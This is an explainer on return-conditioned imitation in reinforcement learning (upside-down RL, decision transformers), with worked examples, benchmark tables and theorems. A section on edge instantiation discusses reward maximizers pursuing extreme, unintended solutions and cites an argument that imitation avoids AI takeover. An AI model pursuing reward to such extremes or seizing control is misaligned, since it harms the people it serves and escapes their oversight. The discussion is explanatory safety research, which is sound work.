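# Return-conditioned imitation and reward maximization

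## What is return-conditioned imitation, and what was it meant to avoid?

Return-conditioned imitation trains an artificial agent on records of past behavior. A model is shown a situation from a past attempt and the total reward that the attempt went on to earn, and it learns to predict which action someone took. To use the model, a person enters a high total, and the agent takes the actions the model predicts. The method appeared in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning, and a well-known version, the decision transformer, followed in 2021. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents and rewards, but their training is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers.

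Suppose we have a log of a simple video game in which every game ends with either 10 points or 0. One position came up in 100 of the games. Players moved left in 80 of them, and 8 of those games ended with 10 points. They moved right in the other 20, and 12 of those ended with 10 points. A model trained only on positions and moves will learn to predict "left" with a probability of 80%. If the model is also given each game's final score, it will learn to predict "right" with a probability of 60% when the score is 10, because players moved right in 12 of the 20 games that ended with 10 points. A user who wants to win can then enter a score of 10 and play the move the model outputs.

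Nothing in the training marks 10 as better than 0. A user who typed in 0 would get the losing players' moves, which are "left" nine times in ten.

### The basic terms

The position on the screen is a *state*, the move is an *action*, and the points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which usually gives each action a probability in each state. A *trajectory* is the record of the states, actions and rewards in one attempt, in order. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, and the *return-to-go* is the part still to come at a given step. The number the user types in is the *target return*.

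The *behavior policy* is the rule, or mixture of rules, that produced the training data. In the example, it is the habits of all the logged players, good and bad. In *offline* learning, the agent has only a fixed set of data, while in *online* learning it also acts in its environment and adds its own attempts to the data. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), return-conditioned imitation began online and later moved offline. *Behavior cloning*, the plain form of imitation, predicts the action from the state and ignores the return.

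A *value function* gives the expected future return from a state under a given policy. A second kind, written Q(s, a) in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the expected return after a particular action in that state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes values from returns, which are easy to confuse with them. A return is the observed result of one trajectory, while a value is a prediction averaged over all possible trajectories. In the example, moving left has a value of 1 point and moving right a value of 6, although no game ended with either score.

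The distribution of actions given the state and the target return is the *return-conditioned policy*. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives it from the behavior policy by Bayes' rule:

P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

The first factor is the behavior policy. The fraction measures how much more often the return follows this action than it follows the state in general. For "right" and 10 points, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2, or the 60% from before. The formula also matters for safety, because if nobody in the data took an action in some state, the first factor is zero and the action's probability is zero for every target return. This is true of the exact distribution, but a neural network only approximates it and may give some probability to actions nobody took.

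### Matching a distribution and maximizing reward

The model learns by *log loss*. For every recorded action, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that action, so a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write out the standard identity behind it:

average log loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

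The entropy is the unpredictability of the data, which training cannot change. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so minimizing log loss means matching the data's distribution. Suppose the move at this position was "right" in 60% of the games that ended with 10 points. A model that predicts "right" with a probability of 60% has an average log loss of 0.67 there. A model that predicts it with a probability of 99%, because right is the better move, has a loss of 1.85. Training on this loss pushes the second model back towards 60%.

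A reward maximizer in the same position moves right every time, because 6 points are more than 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the general point about language models. A generative model is supposed to capture a varied distribution of texts. But if it is trained only to maximize expected reward, the best solution puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text, because any probability on another text lowers the expected reward. According to the paper, this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward function and a search of every possible text.

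Log loss gives as much credit for accurately predicting a bad player's actions as for predicting a good player's. Return conditioning makes this harmless in a method for getting high scores by including the score in the model's input. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), which proposed the idea in the same month as the first papers on upside-down reinforcement learning, describes actions that lead to mediocre returns as "optimal" supervision for a mediocre policy. A lost game is likewise a correct demonstration of how to lose, so a model that is given the score can learn from all the games without mixing them up.

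Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that for most questions put to a language model, the true aim is reward rather than matching the demonstrator's distribution of answers. Someone who needs a proof for a mathematics olympiad needs one correct proof, not the right spread of wordings and styles across all correct proofs. The paper also shows that minimizing log loss can fail to learn a good policy in simple cases where another learner succeeds, because the demonstrator's exact habits may be far harder to learn than the rule for what counts as correct.

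The two objectives are also less distinct than the game suggests. Huang and colleagues show that, when the reward is simply success or failure, reinforcement learning can take the form of distribution matching. The target is the distribution of the model's own successful outputs, and ordinary reward maximization is a first-order approximation to matching it. The remaining difference is that the reinforcement learner's target changes each time the model does, for as long as training continues, whereas an imitator trained on a fixed log has a fixed target.

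### Edge instantiation

One long-standing reason to worry about an agent that maximizes reward is *edge instantiation*, the tendency of a strongly optimized goal to be met by an extreme, unintended solution. The entry on it at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets of water in mind. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. Capping the score at four buckets doesn't prevent the flood, because the agent can still raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling it in case something goes wrong.

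The trouble comes partly from the ambiguous instruction and partly from the search for the highest score. Carrying out an ambiguous instruction at random would usually give an ordinary result, but searching for the highest score systematically leads to extremes of what is possible. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value.

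The apprentice is a thought experiment about very capable agents, and the entry describes the claim that simple repairs will keep failing as a hypothesis. A related result has firmer support. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if an agent's reward differs even rarely from what its designers want, the agent can bring about very bad situations, both in theory and in practice.

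A pure imitator seems much less exposed. Suppose the training data show a hundred human apprentices carrying buckets. Some spill water, but none builds a machine to flood the room. A model that gave flooding a substantial probability would predict the apprentices poorly, and training on log loss would correct it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this argument to AI takeover. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be an extremely bad imitator of humans and easy to tell from a real one. They point out that a reinforcement learner might understand perfectly well what people wanted but would still select its actions by reward.

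*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes somewhat more precise the hope that imitation keeps an agent within the range of what its demonstrators do. It constructs an imitator and proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability stays bounded with the imitator in charge. The guarantee depends on an unusual feature of the imitator, which is designed to underestimate the probability of each action and use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. An ordinary network trained with log loss does not do this.

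Return-conditioned imitation looks at first like a way to have both things: the restraint of an imitator and the scores of a reward maximizer.

### What the inventors claimed

The method's developers presented it as a way to make training work, not as protection against the harm a reward maximizer might do. Supervised learning needs the right answer for each example, but an agent's environment only grades what the agent did. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes Barto and Dietterich's earlier verdict on turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." The usual alternatives were to learn a value function or to search directly for policies with higher returns. Learning a value function often involves updating one estimate from another, and when a large neural network does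 this on data from a different policy, training can become badly unstable. Many such methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which distorts the task.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed a way to avoid all of this, summarized in the subtitle "Don't Predict Rewards - Just Map Them to Actions". Rewards become commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Schmidhuber makes the strong claims that the method "does not even try to modify any weights with the objective of increasing reward" and that it learns "without explicitly maximizing expected rewards".

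Srivastava and colleagues, who built the first working version, illustrate the reversal with a dart player. A conventional agent learns the expected score of each possible throw and picks the throw with the highest one. The upside-down agent learns which throws go with which scores, and produces a throw when given a score. The researchers also write that the method "does not explicitly maximize returns", but the same sentence adds that it relies on exploration to keep discovering trajectories with higher returns, on which the model can then train. The heading of that part of the paper describes an algorithm for maximizing episodic returns, that is, the total reward of each attempt. They later say that the training objective covers all known returns, while the complete algorithm is designed to reach higher ones. The original claim therefore depends heavily on the word "explicitly", since the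 algorithm keeps the best attempts in memory and directs its exploration towards higher returns.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) added an argument that comes closer to edge instantiation, though it does not use the term. Offline algorithms usually need *pessimism*, which means deliberately giving low values to actions with little data. A value function learned from limited data contains errors, so an agent that searches for the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one whose value is overestimated. The decision transformer did well without pessimism. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is because it does not require "explicit optimization using learned functions as objectives", so it does not search for the action with the highest estimated value.

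The Decision Transformer paper presents this as a conjecture, and its experiments don't settle it. On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while conservative Q-learning, a leading pessimistic method, averaged 63.9. This is good evidence that the method could do without pessimism on these tasks, but it doesn't isolate the reason, and it is little evidence about tasks where a high score can accompany a bad outcome. The paper ends with a related warning that, because the model acts by conditioning on desired returns, someone who designs the rewards with bad intentions could produce unintended behavior.

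### Where the reward went

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained plain behavior cloning on only the 10% of the data with the highest returns and compared it with cloning on all the data. The average score across eight data sets rose from 39.5 to 56.7, about level with the decision transformer's 56.1. Both versions used the same kind of loss, which did not include reward, so the whole improvement came from choosing which trajectories to imitate. Setting a target return is a similar choice, except that the user makes it after training.

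In the formal description given by *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), the learned model becomes a policy only after someone supplies a conditioning function, f(s), which sets the return to request in each state. The log loss used in training does not determine f. Users have an obvious reason to set it high, and Schmidhuber suggests, as one option, a target of twice the highest return achieved so far.

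The trained model also contains more information about value than "don't predict rewards" implies. *Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026) combines a return-conditioned action model with a second model of how likely each return is in a given state, and computes Q(s, a) from the two. In the video game, suppose the imitator gives "right" a probability of 60% when conditioned on 10 points and 10% when conditioned on 0 points, and 20% of games from this position end with 10 points. Winning games that went right then make up 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of all games, and losing games that went right make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Moving right therefore wins 12 times in 20, for an expected 6 points, a value the imitator was never trained to predict.

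*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating only successful trajectories exactly solves an optimization problem. It finds the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the behavior policy, and the data determine that distance automatically. Russo regards this as a conservative operation, which supports the hope that return-conditioned imitation would be restrained. But Russo also finds that defining success as a return above some threshold can amplify the improvement while risking misalignment with the true objective. In a random environment, a high target return also favors actions with some chance of a very high return over actions with a high average return, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

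Suppose the log of the hundred apprentices records how much water each one poured, and the highest figure belongs to someone who fell asleep with the tap running. A pure imitator would reproduce this behavior about one time in a hundred. A return-conditioned imitator given the highest figure as its target return would reproduce it every time, even though its training loss included no term for pouring more water. Has the method removed the demand for reward, or moved it from the loss to the input?

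## How do upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers work?

The loss in both methods treats high and low returns alike. Whether the finished agent pursues reward therefore depends on which attempts the network trains on, which returns the algorithm requests while it collects more data, and which return a user enters at the end.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

An upside-down agent acts on a *command* with two parts: a desired return, and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps in which to earn it. Srivastava and colleagues call the network that turns a state and a command into action probabilities the *behavior function*. They explain it with a toy environment. In state s0, action a1 earns 2 points and leads to s1, while action a2 earns 1 point and ends the attempt. In s1 the only action, a3, costs 1 point and ends the attempt. The whole behavior function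 fits into four rows:

| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

The second and third rows both request 1 point from s0. With one step available, a2 earns exactly 1 point. With two steps, the agent has to take a1, which earns 2 points, and then a3, which loses 1. The last row is a command to lose a point, which works like any other command.

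In a realistic task nobody can write this table down, so the agent learns it from its own record. The training procedure picks a past attempt and two moments in it, t1 and t2. It adds up the rewards earned between them and counts the steps. These two numbers become the command that the agent turned out to have carried out, and the action at t1 becomes the right answer. This is called *relabeling*. If an agent with a command to earn 50 points in 10 steps earns only 12, the attempt becomes an example of how to earn 12 points in 10 steps. The loss for each example is the ordinary log loss:

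loss = −log P(action at t1 | state at t1, reward earned from t1 to t2, t2 − t1)

Schmidhuber points out that every pair of moments in an attempt gives a training example, so an attempt of 1,000 steps yields about half a million. Srivastava and colleagues used only segments that ran to the end of an attempt. That discards most of the examples, but it suits tasks where the total score matters, and it leaves the network fewer kinds of command to learn. Schmidhuber also suggests training on commands that ask for "more than this much reward", because far more trajectories satisfy them than satisfy commands for an exact amount.

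### The training loop

Relabeling alone would teach an agent to reproduce whatever returns it had stumbled on. To reach higher ones, Srivastava and colleagues put it inside a loop:

1. The agent acts at random for a few dozen attempts and stores them in a *replay buffer*, its memory of past trajectories.
2. The network trains on relabeled segments from the buffer.
3. The algorithm takes the best attempts in the buffer and computes the mean M and the standard deviation S of their returns. It draws new desired returns uniformly between M and M + S, and sets the horizon to the average length of those attempts.
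4. The agent makes new attempts with these commands. After each step it subtracts the reward received from the desired return, and one from the horizon.
5. The new attempts go into the buffer, which keeps a fixed number of trajectories, those with the highest returns so far. The loop then goes back to step 2.

The loop favours high reward in two ways. The buffer discards the worst attempts, so the network mostly imitates good ones, and the commands in step 3 specify returns at or above the average of the best attempts. Without either of these, the network would still learn to imitate, but nothing would steer it towards high scores.

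Suppose the four best attempts earned 80, 90, 110 and 120 points. M is 100 and S is about 16, so the next commands are for returns between 100 and 116 points. The best attempt has already earned more than that, so the rule can improve the agent without commanding an unprecedented return. If the agent roughly obeys, its new attempts push weaker ones out of the buffer, M rises, and the next commands are for higher returns. Schmidhuber mentions that dropping the less rewarding attempts may make the agent forget how to obey a command for a low return.

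### The first experiments

Srivastava and colleagues compared their agent with two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C. DQN learns the value of each action and takes the best one, while A2C adjusts the policy directly with help from a learned value function. After searching for good settings, they ran each algorithm 20 times with different random seeds, for 10 million steps per run.

In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft and receives a reward or penalty at every step. A return of 100 to 140 means a successful landing, and close-to-optimal policies earn more than 200. Upside-down agents learned to land consistently but did worse than DQN and A2C because some runs stalled at lower scores. The researchers then changed only the timing of the reward, giving it all at the last step, so the total for any sequence of actions stayed the same. With this change, the upside-down agents learned faster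 and more reliably than DQN and A2C, which both struggled. The upside-down agents also comfortably beat both in TakeCover, a game in which the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for each step it survives.

Three environments is a small sample, but the two LunarLander tasks provide a clean comparison. A value learner has to pass a late reward backwards through a long series of estimates, whereas relabeling attaches the final total directly to every action. Srivastava and colleagues also note that people often develop reward functions alongside existing algorithms, which can bias benchmarks in favor of those algorithms.

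After training, the researchers varied the desired return to see whether the agents followed it. On both versions of LunarLander, randomly chosen agents earned roughly the return requested. Another agent solved its task at most settings and did worse only when the requested return was very low. The same training method can therefore produce agents that follow the requested return or mostly ignore it, as later researchers repeatedly found.

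### Decision transformers

The decision transformer keeps the relabeling and drops the loop. It learns offline, and its network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Chen and colleagues write each trajectory as a sequence with three items per step:

return-to-go 1, state 1, action 1, return-to-go 2, state 2, action 2, ...

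In most of the experiments, the network receives the most recent 20 to 50 steps, and a mask hides everything that comes later. At each state it predicts the action that followed. When the actions are a short list of choices, such as joystick moves, training uses log loss. When they are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it uses the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This is equivalent to log loss for a bell curve of fixed width, so the network outputs the average of the recorded actions instead of a distribution over them.

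When the model runs, the program subtracts the reward for each action from the user's target return. The network then uses the updated target and the new state to predict the next action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this subtraction as the method's closed-loop control mechanism. Because the target changes with the rewards received so far, the network predicts one action at a time instead of following a complete plan made in advance.

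Here is an invented game of three rounds. In each round a player picks berries from a near bush for 2 points or from a far bush for 5. The logged players chose at random, so an eighth of them scored 6, three eighths scored 9, three eighths scored 12 and an eighth scored 15. A user enters a target of 9. If the model has learned the data's frequencies exactly, a run might go like this:

| Round | Return-to-go | Probability of far bush | Action taken | Reward | Still to earn |
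|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1/3 | near | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/2 | far | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | near | 2 | 0 |

In round 3 the agent takes the near bush, even though the far one would have given 3 more points, because every logged player with 2 points still to earn took the near one. With a target of 15, the same network chooses the far bush in all three rounds, which is perfect play, although it learned from players who chose at random. The training data and weights are the same in both cases, so only the target the user typed explains the difference. This test-time target is the third point at which a preference for reward can enter, and in a decision transformer trained on an unfiltered log it is the only one.

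Subtracting a penalty, which is a negative reward, raises the return-to-go. If an agent with 10 points still to earn receives a penalty of 3, its return-to-go rises to 13. Srivastava and colleagues, whose agents update the desired return in the same way, cap it at the highest return possible in the environment, since repeated penalties could otherwise make it impossible to achieve.

One of Chen and colleagues' demonstrations does without a user-supplied number, and it shows the preference for reward as a separate term. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, where each step before the goal costs a point, so a high return means a short path. This model predicted returns as well as actions. Left alone, it would have predicted the lengths of typical random walks. The researchers therefore reweighted its predictions:

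P(return) ∝ P(return according to the model) × (weight favoring short paths)^10

The paths it then generated were close to the shortest possible. About 16% of them were new combinations of pieces from different walks, and the rest followed segments already in the data.

### The 2021 results and a correction

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, robot data from the D4RL benchmark, and a small puzzle called Key-to-Door. They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), plain behavior cloning, and *percentile behavior cloning*, which imitates only the trajectories with the highest returns.

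The D4RL comparison needs correcting because Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an older version of the datasets. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on the newer version, which fixed faults in the old one. The table shows both sets of scores.

| Test | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain cloning | Cloning the best trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
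| Four Atari games (professional player = 100) | 97.9 | 107.2 | 60.9 | 9.7 |
| Nine D4RL datasets, as published (expert = 100) | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 | – |
| The same nine, baselines run by Emmons and colleagues | 74.7 | 80.6 | 51.9 | 74.0 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 trajectories | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

On the newer data, the decision transformer trails CQL by 6 points instead of leading by 11, so these datasets provide no evidence that pessimism holds CQL back.

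The Atari averages combine very different results for individual games. The decision transformer scored 267.5 against CQL's 211.1 in Breakout, but 15.4 against 104.2 in Qbert, with only three runs for each game. Imitating only the best trajectories scored far lower on Atari than plain cloning on all the data. The log held 500,000 steps, 1% of the full record, and the best tenth of that was apparently too little to learn a game from images. This is the paper's strongest evidence for conditioning over filtering, and Chen and colleagues conclude that when data are scarce, a return-conditioned model can learn from mediocre attempts that filtering would discard.

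In Key-to-Door, a task with three rooms, the agent earns its only reward by reaching the door in the last room after picking up a key in the first. The training data came from agents moving at random, who succeed about 3% of the time. Plain cloning imitates their behavior and succeeds in 1.6% of attempts. Conditioning on success raises this to 94.6% on the same data. Cloning only the successful trajectories, roughly 300 of the 10,000, does just as well. With 1,000 trajectories, conditioning succeeds in 71.8% of attempts and cloning only the successes in 69.9%. When the outcome is simply success or failure, conditioning on success and discarding the failed trajectories seem to have much the same effect.

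Chen and colleagues point out a practical drawback of percentile cloning: the best percentage to keep can only be found by trying the resulting agents in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. But the best target return also has to be found this way. They based it on an expert's score for most of the robot tasks, but found that half that score worked better for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For two of the Atari games, they set it to about five times the highest return in the data.

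### Two close relatives

Kumar, Peng and Levine, in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at almost the same loop as Srivastava and colleagues, but they derived it from a problem that openly maximizes reward. They look for the distribution of trajectories with the highest expected return among all those that stay within a set distance of the agent's current behavior. The solution gives each trajectory its current probability multiplied by exp(return/β), where a smaller β means a stronger pull towards reward. They then split the solution into two parts:

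new P(trajectory | return) ∝ old P(trajectory | return)

new P(return) ∝ old P(return) × exp(return/β)

The rule for trajectories is pure imitation, and only the rule for choosing which return to request favors higher reward. If 20% of players finish a game with 10 points and the rest with 0, the algorithm should request 10 points in 65% of its attempts when β is 5, and in 97% when β is 2. The two rules together solve a reward-maximization problem, but the network's loss covers only the first. In this sense, the method moves the demand for reward from the loss to the input. The working algorithm approximates the second rule with a bell curve of target returns, and tests the agent at the mean plus one standard deviation.

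The paper's better-performing version replaces the return with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the average from that state. It scored 238 on LunarLander, against about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning, but still fell short of the best conventional algorithms. Computing the advantage requires a value function, which upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to avoid, so the improvement came partly from bringing one back.

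The *RvS* paper tests which components matter. Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary two-layer network, given only the current state and the desired average reward. On the same nine D4RL datasets, it averaged 71.7, close to the decision transformer's 74.7. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests, based on this result, that the performance comes mostly from the conditioning and little from the transformer. That conclusion may not extend to Atari, where the decision transformer's Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 when Chen and colleagues limited its input to a single step.

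What the model conditions on can matter more than the network. In a set of mazes for a four-legged robot, Emmons and colleagues' small network scored 25.6 with a reward target and 53.5 when they gave it the goal's location instead. They also examined a dataset that mixes trajectories from a mediocre walking robot and an expert one. A target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. The agent imitated either the mediocre robot or the expert one and couldn't produce returns in between.

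### How the method has fared since

Research on both methods continues. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes a command and outputs the weights of an entire policy network. *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory but still builds on the 2021 decision transformer's sequence of returns-to-go, observations and actions.

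The case for using the original decision transformer to get high scores is now weaker. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested it where it was supposed to be strongest, on tasks with reward only at the end. They kept the top 10% of trajectories in the D4RL data and trained a small network to imitate them. This network averaged 78.2 against the decision transformer's 75.4 and scored higher on seven of nine datasets, with half the parameters and about a third of the training time. On two robot-arm tasks, where they kept only the successes, imitation scored 89% against the decision transformer's 86%. They argue that when a reward arrives only at the end, the return-to-go just marks which trajectories are good, and a filter can do that with less computation. However, a decision transformer trained only on the filtered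 D4RL data dropped to 72.9, so the model does seem to learn something from the worse attempts.

Return conditioning still compares best with value learning when rewards come late. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) tested both approaches on four datasets from a simulated four-legged robot. With rewards at every step, the decision transformer averaged 97, behind CQL at 105 and another value-based method, implicit Q-learning, at 111. The researchers then replaced the rewards with a single mark per trajectory, 1 for the best quarter and 0 for the rest. The decision transformer scored 99, while CQL fell to 97 and implicit Q-learning to 83. The 2019 LunarLander results showed the same pattern. The test may favor return conditioning somewhat, since a mark for the best quarter is already the kind of label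 that a return-conditioned model needs.

Other researchers have changed how the target enters the network. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that only the latest return-to-go carries information about the future, because the difference between two successive entries is just a reward the agent has already received. Their decoupled decision transformer removes the returns from the sequence and uses the latest one to rescale the network's output just before it predicts the action. The average score over the nine D4RL datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, though nearly half of the gain came from a single dataset.

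Removing the redundancy may not be the main reason for the improvement. When the researchers kept the old design and only hid the earlier returns from the network, the average score barely changed, at 75.3. It probably matters more that the target affects the output more strongly in the new design. The networks in both 2019 papers similarly multiplied the command into their internal signals, and Kumar, Peng and Levine wrote that this keeps the network from ignoring the target. The paper's comparison table also lists the old, low scores for CQL. The new model's lead is about two points when compared with CQL's 80.6 from the newer data.

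*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), by the same group, shortens the sequence in a similar way and describes how users currently choose a target return. They generally set it above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards high rewards, even though a target that is too high or too low generally hurts performance. In practice, then, users set the target more to ask for as much reward as possible than to specify how much they want.

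Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, also describe very large targets as the standard way to test these models. They measured how several versions respond to the target and found a large gap between the return requested and the return achieved. On HalfCheetah, changing the target made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect match for the same robot on one dataset, so the response probably depends on the data and the training. When all the logged trajectories have similar returns, the return barely helps predict which action was taken, so training with log loss does little to make the network use it.

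Yang and Zhang's remedy adds a learned Q-function, which estimates the return that each action leads to. During training, they nudge the target up or down and penalize the network if the estimated value of its action moves the opposite way. The model then follows the target much more closely. They also prove that, with a fixed Q-function and data that cover every action, the policy converges to the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without bound. An explicit reward maximizer would choose the same action.

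## When does conditioning on a return amount to maximizing reward?

An agent conditioned on the highest possible return acts optimally if its environment is deterministic, the data contain that return, and the user knows what it is. Otherwise, conditioning may still improve on the behavior policy, but the agent can also perform far worse than the best policy, even in a deterministic environment.

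### The policy that Bayes' rule gives

Since training on log loss matches the frequencies in the data, unlimited data and a large enough network would produce P(action | state, return) exactly. To see what this policy does, we can write the share of games with a certain action and a certain return in two ways:

P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) = P(return | state) × P(action | state, return)

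Dividing both sides by P(return | state), and putting the user's target in place of the return, gives the formula introduced earlier for the ideal return-conditioned policy:

P(action | state, target) = P(action | state) × P(target | state, action) / P(target | state)

The denominator is the same for every action, so it drops out when we compare two of them. In the earlier video game, players moved left in 80 of 100 games and won 10% of those, and they moved right in 20 and won 60%. For a target of 10 points, the odds of right over left are:

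(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.1) = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5

These odds correspond to the 60% probability of moving right found earlier. An accurate predictor has to favor actions that make the target likely, because those actions came before the target more often than their overall frequency would suggest. If the target is a high return, prediction alone produces a preference for actions that tend to lead to high returns.

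However, the formula still depends on how often the behavior policy chose each action. Suppose players had moved right in only 10 of the 100 games, with the chance of winning after each move unchanged. They would then have won 9 games after moving left and 6 after moving right. A model conditioned on winning would move left 60% of the time, although a reward maximizer would always move right.

The term P(target | state, action) is also the probability of reaching the target when the behavior policy makes all the later moves. If a move guarantees a win with correct play but the logged players usually failed to win after it, the formula gives the move little weight. The term may therefore be a poor guide to the move's value for a player who continues well.

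### When the agent earns what the user requests

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* proves how far the ideal policy can fall short of its target. The theorem covers tasks with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so no return is higher than H. It makes three assumptions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behavior policy earns exactly the target return with a probability of at least α.
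2. **Near determinism.** After any action in any state, the probability that the reward or the next state differs from a fixed, predictable result is at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
3. **Consistency.** After each step, the target falls by the reward just received, as it does in a decision transformer.

Under these assumptions:

average target − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

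In a 10-step task where the environment departs from its predictable course at most once in 1,000 steps, and the behavior policy reaches the target in a tenth of its attempts, the bound is 0.001 × (10 + 2) × 100 = 1.2 points. An agent with a target of 8 points will therefore earn at least 6.8 on average. If the behavior policy reaches the target only once in 100 attempts, the bound becomes 0.001 × (100 + 2) × 100 = 10.2 points, which is vacuous because no agent can miss its target by more than 10 points in this task. At once in 1,000 attempts, the bound is 100.2 points. Longer tasks can also make the bound vacuous. With 100 steps and a target reached in a tenth of attempts, it is 120 points, which exceeds the maximum return of 100.

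These are worst cases, and the shortfall in a particular task may be much smaller. But the paper gives simple gambles in which the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so no better general guarantee of this form is possible.

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the bound is zero for any positive coverage. The berry-picking game, in which the logged players chose at random between 2 points at the near bush and 5 at the far bush in each of three rounds, shows why. There are three ways to score 9, because the single visit to the far bush can come in any round. Each has a probability of 1/8 under the behavior policy, for a total of 3/8. An agent with a target of 9 plays near, far, near with a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3, which is 1/8 divided by 3/8.

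The same cancellation happens in any deterministic task. At each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the behavior policy's probability of an action by the chance of earning what remains of the target from the next state, and divides by the chance of earning the rest of the target from the current state. The intermediate chances cancel when we multiply the steps together, so the agent produces only action sequences that earn the target, in proportion to how often the behavior policy would produce them. Randomness disturbs the cancellation by at most ε(1/α + 1) per step. Over H steps, with a return of up to H, this contributes ε(1/α + 1)H² to the bound. The remaining εH² covers the chance that the environment departs from its predictable course while the agent is acting.

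The theorem is about earning the requested return, whether that return is high or low. With a target of 6, the berry picker visits the near bush three times and earns exactly 6. Maximizing reward also requires the right target. According to a corollary in the same paper, the return-conditioned policy is optimal if the environment is deterministic, the coverage is above zero, and the target from each starting state equals the optimal value there. This is why a target of 15 produced perfect play in the berry game. When the environment is only nearly deterministic, a suitable target keeps the agent within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the optimal policy, or 1.3 points in the first example above.

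Users can't easily know the optimal value from every starting state. Value-learning methods estimate it from the data. Their guarantees require enough data on the individual states and actions that a good policy would use, but they don't require a nearly deterministic environment or any particular return in the data. However, the guarantees also require a network that can represent the result of updating any of its own value estimates. This is a stronger requirement than for a return-conditioned network, which only has to represent the distribution of actions in the data.

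A trained network also falls short of the ideal policy. The paper bounds this loss by (C/α)H²√(2L), where L is the network's excess log loss and C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the behavior policy visit a state. Here the target's coverage must be at least α at every state along the way. In the 10-step task with a coverage of a tenth, even if C is 1, L must be below 0.0000005 to guarantee a loss of less than one point. The part of the bound that depends on data shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. This guarantee is too weak to explain the good scores of decision transformers on robot benchmarks, which must depend on helpful features of those tasks that the theorem does not assume.

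### Joining good parts of different trajectories

Suppose two couriers drive from a depot to a warehouse and then on to a customer. The first takes the highway to the warehouse for 8 points and then a back road for 1, for a total of 9. The second takes a back road to the warehouse for 2 points and then the highway for 6, for a total of 8. A courier who took both highways would earn 14.

A return-conditioned agent trained on these two trips won't find the 14-point trip that combines parts of both. With a target of 9, it takes the first highway and earns 8 points, which leaves a return-to-go of 1. The only courier in the data with 1 point still to earn at the warehouse took the back road, so the agent does too. A target of 14 doesn't help, because no courier in the data earned 14 points and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A value learner finds the 14-point trip by adding the 8 points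 for reaching the warehouse by highway to the 6 points that the best continuation earns from there.

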